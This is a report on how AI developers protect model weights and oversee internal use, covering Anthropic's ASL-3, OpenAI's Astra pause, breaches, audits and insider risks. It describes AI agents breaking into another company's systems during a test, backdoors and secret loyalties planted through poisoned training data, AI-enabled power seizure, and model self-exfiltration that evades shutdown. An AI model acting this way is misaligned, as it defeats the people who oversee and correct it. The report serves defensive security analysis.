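Anthropic began preparing before it had a model that clearly needed stronger protection. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold that the company kept it at its baseline standard, ASL-2. But the model had improved on some test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model, even if it had not yet found that the model required it. Anthropic wanted the protections ready in advance and expected to need time to improve them.

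Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon, though the results did not prove that it could. The company activated ASL-3 when it launched the model on 22 May 2025 and kept testing, saying that it might return to ASL-2 if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

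Anthropic's framework left it little choice but to apply the higher security standard, though the company called this a precaution. It had promised that standard for any model it had not shown to be far enough below a threshold. The real precaution was starting work on the security early, because otherwise a model might have needed the standard before Anthropic could meet it.

The company reported more than 100 new security controls. It had planned them around six kinds of attack, which range from infecting an employee's laptop to compromising a software supplier or coercing staff. Anthropic singled out four controls:

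- An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically.
- Limits on outgoing data slow the flow of information from the systems that hold weights.
- Company devices run only approved programs, which blocks less sophisticated malicious software.
- Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps to review routine changes.

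The limits on outgoing data were still preliminary. Anthropic expected them to eventually become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Building the limits had already helped the company, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. A rule requiring two approvals gives less protection if some people or systems are exempt, and the company did not say how many exemptions it had made. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range anticipated in the standard.

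It is less clear how well Anthropic protected Opus 4 before the launch. The company says it activated ASL-3 with the launch but does not date the individual controls. Some of them were certainly older. Anthropic had written about two-person approval in July 2023, and in October 2024 it said that many of its planned ASL-3 security measures were already in place. The weights therefore probably had much of the new protection while staff tested and used the model, but the public record does not show that they had all of it.

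Anthropic's framework at the time applied even to models the company only stored, so the duty should have begun when Anthropic first concluded that it could not clear Opus 4, rather than on launch day. Anthropic's report does not give the date of that conclusion.

### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. It now excluded all insiders working for or under pressure from a state, along with all "sophisticated insiders". A sophisticated insider here is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard still had to protect against employees without such access.

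Anthropic described the revision as minor. At this level, it was more concerned about jailbreaks and sabotage by AI systems than about stolen weights.

Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic did not explain which systems "process model weights". If the phrase includes every system where researchers work directly with a model, the exclusion could apply to a large share of the technical staff. The standard still covered criminal hackers, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not well protected against a researcher with access may not be well protected against a hacker using that researcher's login.

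The critics also questioned Anthropic's reasons. Thieves might take a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. Theft could also matter a good deal for automated research, because a stolen model that could do the work of a junior researcher might help a less careful developer catch up.

Anthropic's controls address some of this criticism. The two-approval rule applies to the employees whom the company excluded, and it would hinder a dishonest researcher or a hacker who had stolen one researcher's login. However, Anthropic no longer promised that its security would be strong enough to stop them. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders, the change also left ASL-3 weaker than SL3 in this respect.

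The timing led to a further suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the standard because its security fell short. If the company had decided before 14 May that it could not clear Opus 4, its security had to meet the older, broader standard for at least a few days. It may have met that standard, perhaps with temporary measures. Outsiders do not have the information to tell whether it did.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made a separate complaint about the same launch. It reported that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without meeting a commitment in its 2023 policy about the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic had since changed that commitment. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its list of policy versions, although the list did not highlight it.

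### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI was already tightening its security when it became concerned about Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on other models had broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused its leading models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could safely resume.

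On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above High.

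Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI said it was strengthening the protection and encryption of its more capable models' weights, restricting the models' access to networks and tools, and isolating the environments in which it tested them. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. A few days after that report, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

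The table shows what stopped and what resumed.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then restored some of them |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Some Astra training and testing now met the new requirements, but many jobs were still paused and the largest planned training run was on hold |
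| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run after putting new security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first so that it could resume before other projects. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total cost in money. It estimated that its new monitoring of model activity used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity itself, and it gave no separate figure for protecting the weights.

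Most of the disruption seems to have come from containing the model rather than from preventing theft. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names only two routes to severe harm that the company's protections had to cover: malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. It does not treat theft as a separate route, though a thief would be a malicious user whom OpenAI's filters could not block.

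It is also hard to judge how much stronger the protection of the weights became. In May 2026, OpenAI already listed encryption in storage and transit among its controls for unreleased weights. Its August announcements do not explain what the enhanced encryption added.

OpenAI's response was milder than its framework had suggested it would be. In 2025 it had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had written a suitable security standard. In August it stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were the required standard, or that the promise did not apply until 1 September, when it formally found that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. A partial pause may also protect the weights as effectively as a full one if the remaining work is secure enough. But OpenAI drew up the controls within a few weeks, under pressure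 to resume research, and decided for itself whether they were sufficient.

The companies also did the work at different stages. Anthropic decided to build ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 would need it, and its report mentions no pause in training. OpenAI had to move research that was already running onto more secure systems. Until then, Astra's weights had only the company's earlier protection, even though the model may already have had the abilities that worried OpenAI.

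### How strong is the protection?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates that the leading companies are at about SL3, which should disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. The article does not grade the companies individually or report on an inspection of any of them, so the estimate is best read as an informed judgement.

Some individual measures belong higher on the scale. The article classes Anthropic's rule that devices run only approved software as an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are also a step toward SL4, but the company enforces them through its network, while SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. There are some signs that OpenAI is taking similar steps, though it has published less detail. A company with only a few SL4 measures does not reach SL4, because an attacker can choose a route those measures don't cover.

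Anthropic's statements are consistent with the estimate. ASL-3 was not meant to stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers but cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Google had less occasion to show that it met its recommended security levels. In its November 2025 comparison of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Google's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. It had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, though, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections. The institute found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so outsiders had no comparable promise to check.

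The gap between SL3 and what a state could do matters more now than it did for Opus 4. Anthropic left targeted state attacks out of ASL-3, reasoning that the model would add little to what such attackers could already do. That was reasonable for a model that might help amateurs make known weapons, but it is a much weaker argument for a model like Astra, which, according to OpenAI, found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and turned them into a working attack. Intelligence agencies look for such flaws themselves, so they would have an obvious reason to steal a model that finds them quickly.

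AI could also make SL3 harder to maintain. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. RAND defined its attackers in 2024 by their people, time and money, but a criminal group with a strong hacking model may now be able to do work that used to require a much larger team. If so, a company that keeps the same controls could drop to a lower security level.

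The article proposes that companies start by securing the internal models that pose more risk than their best public model. These could include versions without refusal training or versions trained to have dangerous skills. Each would get security designed to withstand at least OC4 attacks, meaning standard operations by leading states. Companies could try out stronger security on these models before extending it to the rest. They would need a complete list of their internal models, including research versions that they never plan to release and may never have tested for dangerous abilities.

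Even this narrower plan would be demanding. According to the article, proposals that ignore the burden on companies and their staff will lead to more inertia. That burden would fall most heavily on researchers who need fast, flexible access to models, and these researchers also work with many of the riskiest versions.

### Known breaches

Outsiders who break into an AI company may steal source code, steal research plans, or use a model without permission, but they get the model itself only if they copy its weights.

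*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists four incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It relies on earlier reporting for its accounts of them.

| Incident | What outsiders reached | Did they copy weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Private information about the company's technology, after a hacker got into its internal messaging system | Not reported |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Information about the unannounced Mythos Preview, through a wrongly configured publishing system | Not reported |
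| Anthropic, later in March 2026 | Source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, which the company exposed by mistake | Not reported |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos Preview itself, through access that the company had given to a contractor | Not reported |

The most serious incident involving an unreleased model occurred in April 2026, when a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to selected partners. The group could therefore use the hacking abilities that Anthropic was trying to keep from the public.

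Stronger protection of the weights might not have prevented this, because the users needed only a working login or connection, not a copy of the weights. Anthropic could end their access once it found out. But the incident also shows that someone with unauthorised access could distil a model, by training an imitation on its answers, before its general release. Rate limits and account monitoring are the main defences against distillation, and they matter as soon as a company gives contractors or partners access.

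The article takes Anthropic's incidents as evidence of a low baseline of security. They suggest weaknesses in how the company managed contractors and published material. They are weaker evidence about the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic keeps separate and guards more heavily. Still, a thief could start with a contractor's access and try to extend it to reach the weights, and Anthropic includes this kind of attack in its own list of likely ones.

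None of the four incidents is known to have involved the theft of unreleased weights, but this is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Advanced attacks by governments often stay secret, as RAND's experts pointed out, and the EU and state reporting rules would not necessarily make a theft public. A company may also fail to notice a careful theft, because it still has the original file.

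### Who checks the security?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have met their standards. At Anthropic, the decision to activate ASL-3 belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on how well the safeguards work. These people can see details that outsiders cannot, but they work for companies that want to release their models.

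Vague standards make such decisions harder to challenge. The institute observes that Anthropic describes its ASL-3 measures as broad outcomes, without measurable procedures, and that OpenAI's framework gives only illustrative examples. An employee who thought the company had fallen short would often have to dispute its judgement, because there would be no numerical target to cite.

Self-assessment has uncovered some failures. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its framework. It reported that it had finished one round of dangerous-capability tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. These lapses were in the testing that triggers the security duty, not in the security itself, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. In early 2026, it gave employees an informal way to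 ask about possible violations, alongside its formal reporting channels.

Anthropic has certificates or audit reports from outside auditors under several common standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and, for the management of AI systems, ISO 42001. These are good evidence that a company has organised its security in a recognised way, but they do not place the company on RAND's scale or show whether a criminal gang could copy the weights.

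Specialists that Anthropic hires can examine more of the details. Outside auditors reviewed the company's early design for ASL-3, and Anthropic said they suggested important improvements. The company also hires penetration testers to attack its systems and rewards people who report flaws. It has reason not to publish detailed findings, which would help real attackers. Readers of its May 2025 report therefore learned that experts had looked for weaknesses, but not how serious those weaknesses were or whether the company had fixed them all.

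Since then, Anthropic has given some outsiders a stronger position. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot veto their reports.

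Such evaluators could notice gaps between what a company has promised and what its staff do every day, which an auditor on a short visit might miss. They may not replace a team that tries to break in. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this kind of access, but does not say whether the evaluators will test the protection of weights.

OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but it did not say that they would inspect its security. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside groups that ran high-risk tests. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but those audits will still assess a company against its own framework.

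### Anthropic's security goals

Anthropic publishes dated security goals in its roadmap, so outsiders can at least compare its progress with its plans. It removes sensitive details from the public version and gives the full text to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it has missed it.

Anthropic's broadest goal is to complete a "strong majority" of the important security improvements on its list by 1 July 2027. It reasons that an attacker will look for the weakest point. In October 2026 it added goals for securing data centres physically and for securing the machines and software its models run on. Both kinds of security matter more to the company as it builds its own data centres and relies less on rented cloud services.

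Anthropic plans to have central records of AI development work in place by 1 January 2027. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by outside attackers, employees and Anthropic's own models, which could help the company detect a theft sooner.

Anthropic has also finished some early research on much stronger security. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to build a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. The company wanted to learn how much this would slow its work. It planned to list the necessary components and estimate the costs by 15 May 2026. Ten days before then, it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on the broader list of improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

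In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the main parts of this goal. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure how much productivity fell, and begun using some of the necessary controls. It had not focused on the physical protection in the original plan, and it did not publish the productivity results. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is a more hopeful position than in May, but running a finished model in isolation is a narrower task than moving a whole research programme into isolation.

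Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that an attacker had replaced or altered the model. While building it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all the text that its models process internally. The signatures have exposed one rare and harmless fault. This work would not detect a thief who only copied the weights, because copying them does not change the model's answers.

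The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's "public goals" are not commitments, and that even its formal commitments now leave it to judge its own arguments. The record so far gives some support to both sides. Anthropic has published and explained its delays, which makes it easier to hold to account than a company that sets no dates. But it also judged a goal broadly achieved although part of the original plan was missing, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

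There may be little time left. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to SL4 for models that can do this to AI research. Anthropic expects to have finished most of its current goals by then, and the several it names include the central records and the research on extreme security. It does not name the broad list of improvements, which is not due until July.

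## What can people inside the company still do?

Weight security controls who can copy or change a model's weights. It does much less to limit what authorised people do with the model once it is running. An engineer could ask an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, or an executive could use it to gain political influence, without having a copy of the weights.

In their proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Delaney and colleagues list three serious harms that a dishonest insider could do: stealing the weights, using the model to cause a catastrophe, and sabotaging the company's research, for example by tampering with the training of later models. Research on these dangers relies heavily on hypothetical cases, partly because companies publish so little about how they use their models internally.

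### An employee misuses a model

A biologist on a company's testing team with access to a model that never refuses a request could use it to work out how to make a pathogen, then leave with the instructions. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, "helpful only" versions that could allow this are common at leading companies. Companies may also train a version on biological data to find out how dangerous a model could become.

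Weight security would stop the biologist from taking the model out of the company, but it would not stop the biologist from taking its answers. In the earlier example of a 2-terabyte model, a limit on outgoing data that would stretch the theft of the full weights to 20 years would still allow about 500 words a second. At that rate, the biologist could send out several pages of instructions in a few seconds. The biologist could also write them down.

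To prevent this kind of misuse, a company has to control how its staff use the model. It can give fewer people access to versions without safeguards, record their sessions and look for unusual requests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cited evidence that companies were not monitoring internal use. Anthropic has since run automated checks on its employees' sessions with at least one model, Mythos Preview.

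Google has concluded that baseline measures, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address insider misuse at its current thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It requires no additional measures at these thresholds but keeps watching for future risks.

This position is reasonable in some ways. A company can investigate its own staff, and limiting access to a small group lowers the risk even if background checks catch nobody. To use invented numbers, suppose each person with access to an unrestricted model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting a catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries that year is about 0.5 percent if 500 people have access, and about 0.02 percent if 20 do.

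However, Google's framework gives no evidence for its conclusion, such as the number of people who can use models without safeguards. Background checks mostly cover a person's past, but an employee may later develop a grievance or come under pressure from a foreign state. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class vetting cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Access restrictions also do little to reduce the risk from people whose jobs require access.

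Delaney and colleagues suggest evidence that would make a claim like Google's easier to test. A company would consider whether insiders have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm:

- For means, it would measure how much more an internal model helps with weapons or hacking than the models anyone can already use. If the difference is small, a dishonest employee gains little from working there.
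- For motive, it would describe how it vets staff and report how many people it had flagged as possible risks.
- For opportunity, it would count the people with each kind of access and hire testers to imitate an insider, including one working with a foreign intelligence service.

Arguments that insiders lack the means to cause harm are the most likely to fail as models improve. A model that can do the work of a skilled accomplice makes a lone employee more dangerous, even if the company vets its staff as well as before. Google's conclusion is therefore most convincing for its present thresholds, and Google would need to reconsider it for much more capable models.

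### Leaders use a model to gain power

The people who decide who gets access to a model could also misuse it. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. The group might start by using it for ordinary business and gradually turn to their own goals. The model could write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes.

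An executive who wants to abuse a company's power normally needs staff to carry out the plan, and they may object, keep records or tell someone. A coup usually needs even more people. If a capable model could do most of their work, a very small group might be able to act without persuading anyone else.

In the most extreme version, the group seizes control of a government. Stix and colleagues describe several ways this might happen, including hacking automated military systems, secretly developing new weapons and paralysing the government's response before anyone can organise resistance. Power could also shift without a plot if a government came to depend on one company's model for intelligence and strategic advice, which would give that company political influence nobody had voted for.

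The scenario depends on a model that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as persuasion, hacking and military command. The group would probably also need a substantial lead, since governments and rival companies with similar models could use them for defence. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. They think a company could gain such a lead by using AI to speed up its research, which would make a seizure of power more plausible than it is when several companies are closely matched.

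Weight security could stop a foreign government, or a rogue employee acting alone, from stealing the model and using it in the same way. It does little to stop leaders who already have permission to use the model and can change the rules. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

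Tight security could even help such a group. If only a few people can use a model or know what it can do, fewer people can notice or object. Stix and colleagues recognise this problem but still recommend security of at least SL4 by the time a model can replace a top AI researcher, along with limits on the company's leaders.

Stix and colleagues mainly propose a written policy on who may use each internal model and for what purpose, enforced by a dedicated board. The board would make the final decisions about internal use. It could review usage every day, check who has access and order outside assessments. Automated tools would flag unusual activity and lock out people who broke the rules. Stix and colleagues also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model could help someone seize power and whether it would agree to.

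The board's effectiveness would depend on who sat on it. Employees would have trouble stopping a chief executive they report to. Stix and colleagues allow for a board of outsiders or a team from a government agency. Outsiders would be more independent, but they would need access to usage records that the company's leaders could not edit. A government team would have more authority, though officials could also be tempted to use the model to gain power.

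Google's position on insiders is least convincing for this risk. Its thresholds cover the abilities an executive would misuse by using a model for large-scale manipulation or hacking. But background checks are unlikely to show how someone will behave with a kind of power that nobody has had before, and access restrictions do not stop a person who can approve exceptions to them.

### Someone secretly alters a model

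An insider could also change a model so that it serves the insider while other people use it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The simplest serious form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when the model encounters a trigger. For example, a model might write good code for most customers but insert subtle security flaws when it recognises a government project.

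A more advanced model could have a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, defines this as advancing a particular actor's interests without telling users, operators or auditors. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about models that would plan on the attacker's behalf in many situations, without a trigger. They judged that models at the time could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

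Simpler versions are already possible. Researchers have trained secret loyalties into openly available models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors who only questioned the model mostly missed the loyalty planted in it.

An insider could use the training data to plant a backdoor or a loyalty in a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider post-training especially vulnerable because most of its data is private, so companies may check it less carefully than data from the internet. An insider can also study the company's filters and design examples to get past them. The insider may not need many examples. In research by Anthropic, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In another experiment, an AI system failed to filter the harmful examples out of the training data even after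 researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

Security against unauthorised changes helps with some of these attacks. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one engineer to alter a model alone. A company can also record a checksum, a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, and check that the file it is running matches. This would reveal that someone had swapped the approved model for another, but not that the model had acquired a loyalty during training, because the approved weights would already contain it.

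The harder problem is that training a model means changing its weights, so the people who train it are authorised to change them. California's law and Google's framework both refer to *unauthorised* modification. Banerjee and Aarne use a wider definition that covers any secret or unauthorised change. Under their definition, training a loyalty into the model on an executive's secret orders would still be a breach, even if everyone involved had permission to work on the model.

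People inside the company may also be able to change a model's behavior without changing its weights. A model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company, before it receives a user's request. Stix and colleagues note that an employee who could rewrite this prompt could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. They cite reports, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, that the system prompt for xAI's Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product, and far fewer people would have a chance to notice similar instructions in an internal model.

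Protection against authorised people has to include good records and someone independent to check them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data and prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt. It also proposes that they audit each trained model by questioning it and examining its internal workings. A dishonest engineer could still add harmful data, but could not later remove the evidence. If the company's leaders had ordered the change, the record would help only if someone outside their control could read it.

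Banerjee and Aarne add that companies should watch for harmful behaviour while a model is in use, because no audit can guarantee that it is clean. They consider all the available defences significantly underdeveloped. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more hopeful, partly because a secret loyalty has to favour a particular person or organisation. Investigators can test whether a model treats them differently, which may be easier than looking for every possible kind of bad behaviour.

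Google uses background checks and access restrictions to prevent tampering. Its Security Level 2+ may also include a review of training data for signs of tampering, and its level 3 may include measures that stop anyone from gaining access alone. Both could be useful against a single dishonest engineer, but would be less useful against a group that included the people responsible for the reviews.

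### The company speeds up its research out of sight

A company can also create a danger without anyone misusing or altering a model. If it uses AI to improve its own AI much faster, the rest of the world may have little warning of what is coming. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. They start with an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a company can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that using AI for this research makes the algorithms nine times as efficient each year.

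After *t* years, efficiency has risen by a factor of 3^*t* at the old pace and 9^*t* at the new one. The company reaches a threefold improvement when 9^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = 0.5, so it makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. This doubles the rate of progress, rather than tripling it as Stix and colleagues say. If the rate had tripled, efficiency would rise 27-fold in a year, and the company would make the same progress in four months.

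A doubling no longer looks far-fetched. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), another report from Apollo Research, cites METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's internal AI systems are probably contributing. By the company's count, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time.

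Weight security can stop a thief from using a company's model to catch up, but it does not slow the company or show outsiders how quickly the company is progressing. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress by testing public models and watching companies buy more hardware. Stix and colleagues argue that neither method would reveal rapid progress that came mainly from better software and stayed inside the company.

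The gap between internal and public models could also grow. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. Governments might then prepare for the abilities of public models while a company was already using a much stronger one internally.

Faster research is not harmful in itself, and it could include work on safety. Companies have also voluntarily disclosed a good deal, but outsiders cannot compare these disclosures or count on getting them. For example, Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour, and neither figure can be converted into the other. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to choose common measures, which companies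 would report directly to the government.

Google's statement about insider misuse does not address this risk, because the staff involved would be doing what the company wanted. Its safeguards for high-risk internal use of models that can do AI research are meant to prevent severe harm, not to keep the public informed. Google aims to share information with governments if a model reaches one of its main thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but this aim would not apply if Google believed it had dealt with the risk.

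### How outsiders could check without weakening security

Secrecy protects a company from spies, but it also makes wrongdoing and bad decisions harder to notice. Employees are often the only people who can raise the alarm about an unreleased model. For example, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security months before OpenAI's models broke out of their tests. The executives ignored the warnings and said the tests had to move quickly so the company could release the models on time.

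The investigation appeared in late September 2026, more than two months after the July attack on Hugging Face. When a product is public, customers and researchers can find problems, and the company often improves it in response. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use brings no comparable outside pressure. If a company also lets fewer employees know about a model, internal warnings become less likely too.

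Security and outside scrutiny conflict less if the company separates access to the weights from access to information about how it uses them. An inspector can learn who used a model without safeguards, or how much research AI is doing, without being able to copy the model. Some of this information is still sensitive. A dishonest employee could learn what to avoid from a detailed account of how the company monitors its staff, so Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators.

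Their proposal would also have companies put more information in the regular summaries that state laws require. A company would report on any internal system that was riskier than its public ones because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that made its goals harder to check. If a change seriously undermined the company's argument that internal use was safe, the company would have 14 days to submit a new argument. Otherwise it would report every three months. Each report would include the strongest arguments against the company's own conclusions.

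Reports to regulators would help them notice an employee's unusual access or a sudden increase in AI research. They would be less useful against a company's leaders, who could influence what the reports contained. Delaney and colleagues accept that reports cannot replace technical safeguards and are valuable only if regulators have the expertise to assess them.

Vetted reviewers inside the company could check whether such reports were accurate. Stix and colleagues suggest bringing in outside experts who sign confidentiality agreements and work in a secure room they cannot take information out of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for examining internal use in this way, because other outside overseers often lack the necessary access to a company's systems and daily practices. METR's staff at Anthropic are an early example.

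Technology could reduce the number of people who need to be in the building. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes research into secure systems that would let authorities monitor how companies use their most capable models internally. A government might then learn that AI had taken over much more of a company's research without seeing the research itself. These systems would need strong protection because a spy could learn a lot from the same information.

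Reviewers with broad access are also insiders, and a foreign state could try to recruit them. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to vet reviewers and limit what they publish, but could use the same powers to choose friendly reviewers or hide embarrassing findings. What reviewers find also depends on what they are told to examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* concentrates on how companies monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do and whether the models behave as intended. To detect misuse by a company's leaders, reviewers would also need the leaders' usage records and the right to report their findings to someone outside the company.

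## What can the model itself still do?

Companies increasingly use their models as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. An agent can take harmful actions that nobody asked for, using access the company gave it for ordinary work. Weight security does little to prevent this, because it mainly keeps attackers away from the weights, and the model is already running inside the company.

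### A thief and an internal model start in different places

A thief starts outside the company without the model, and weight security makes the weights harder to steal. A thief who succeeds still has to find chips to run the model, and has to launch any attack from machines outside the company.

A model in internal use already has most of what the thief lacks. The company runs it on its own chips, and staff give it tools and login credentials for its work. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), once employees start using an OpenAI model for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this step a major change in risk because the model's actions then directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

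RAND's scale does not fit this situation well because it grades attackers by their resources, and a model inside a company needs no budget of its own. A capable model could also combine an employee's access with an expert's skill, and a company can run many copies at once. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids flow.

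Google accepts that RAND did not design the scale for dangers from the model itself. The scale can still help a company decide how well to guard the weights, but it is much less useful for deciding how much access the model should have. Even if a red team tried for months to steal the weights and failed, Google would not know what a model with an engineer's login could do.

OpenAI now uses "security" more broadly. In August 2026, it said its security measures "limit what AI systems can access or affect", whereas RAND's measures mostly limit who can access the AI system. Some controls do both, but a company that is good at keeping thieves out could still be bad at limiting what its own models can do.

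### The model copies its own weights

The danger closest to ordinary theft is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a computer outside the company's control. The company could not retrain the copy or switch it off.

Google claims that its security measures also protect against self-exfiltration. This is reasonable for measures that work the same way no matter who is copying the weights. For example, a strict limit on outgoing data would slow a model as much as it would slow a criminal. Requiring two people to approve each full copy should also help, as long as the model cannot use their logins.

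Measures designed for people help less against a model. A company cannot run a background check on a model or rely on colleagues to notice warning signs such as money troubles. Some research agents are on the access lists for the weights, so those lists don't protect the weights from them. Automation could also weaken the approval rule. Anthropic already has Claude help review routine code changes, and if a company let AI approve requests to copy the weights, a model might review a request from another copy of itself.

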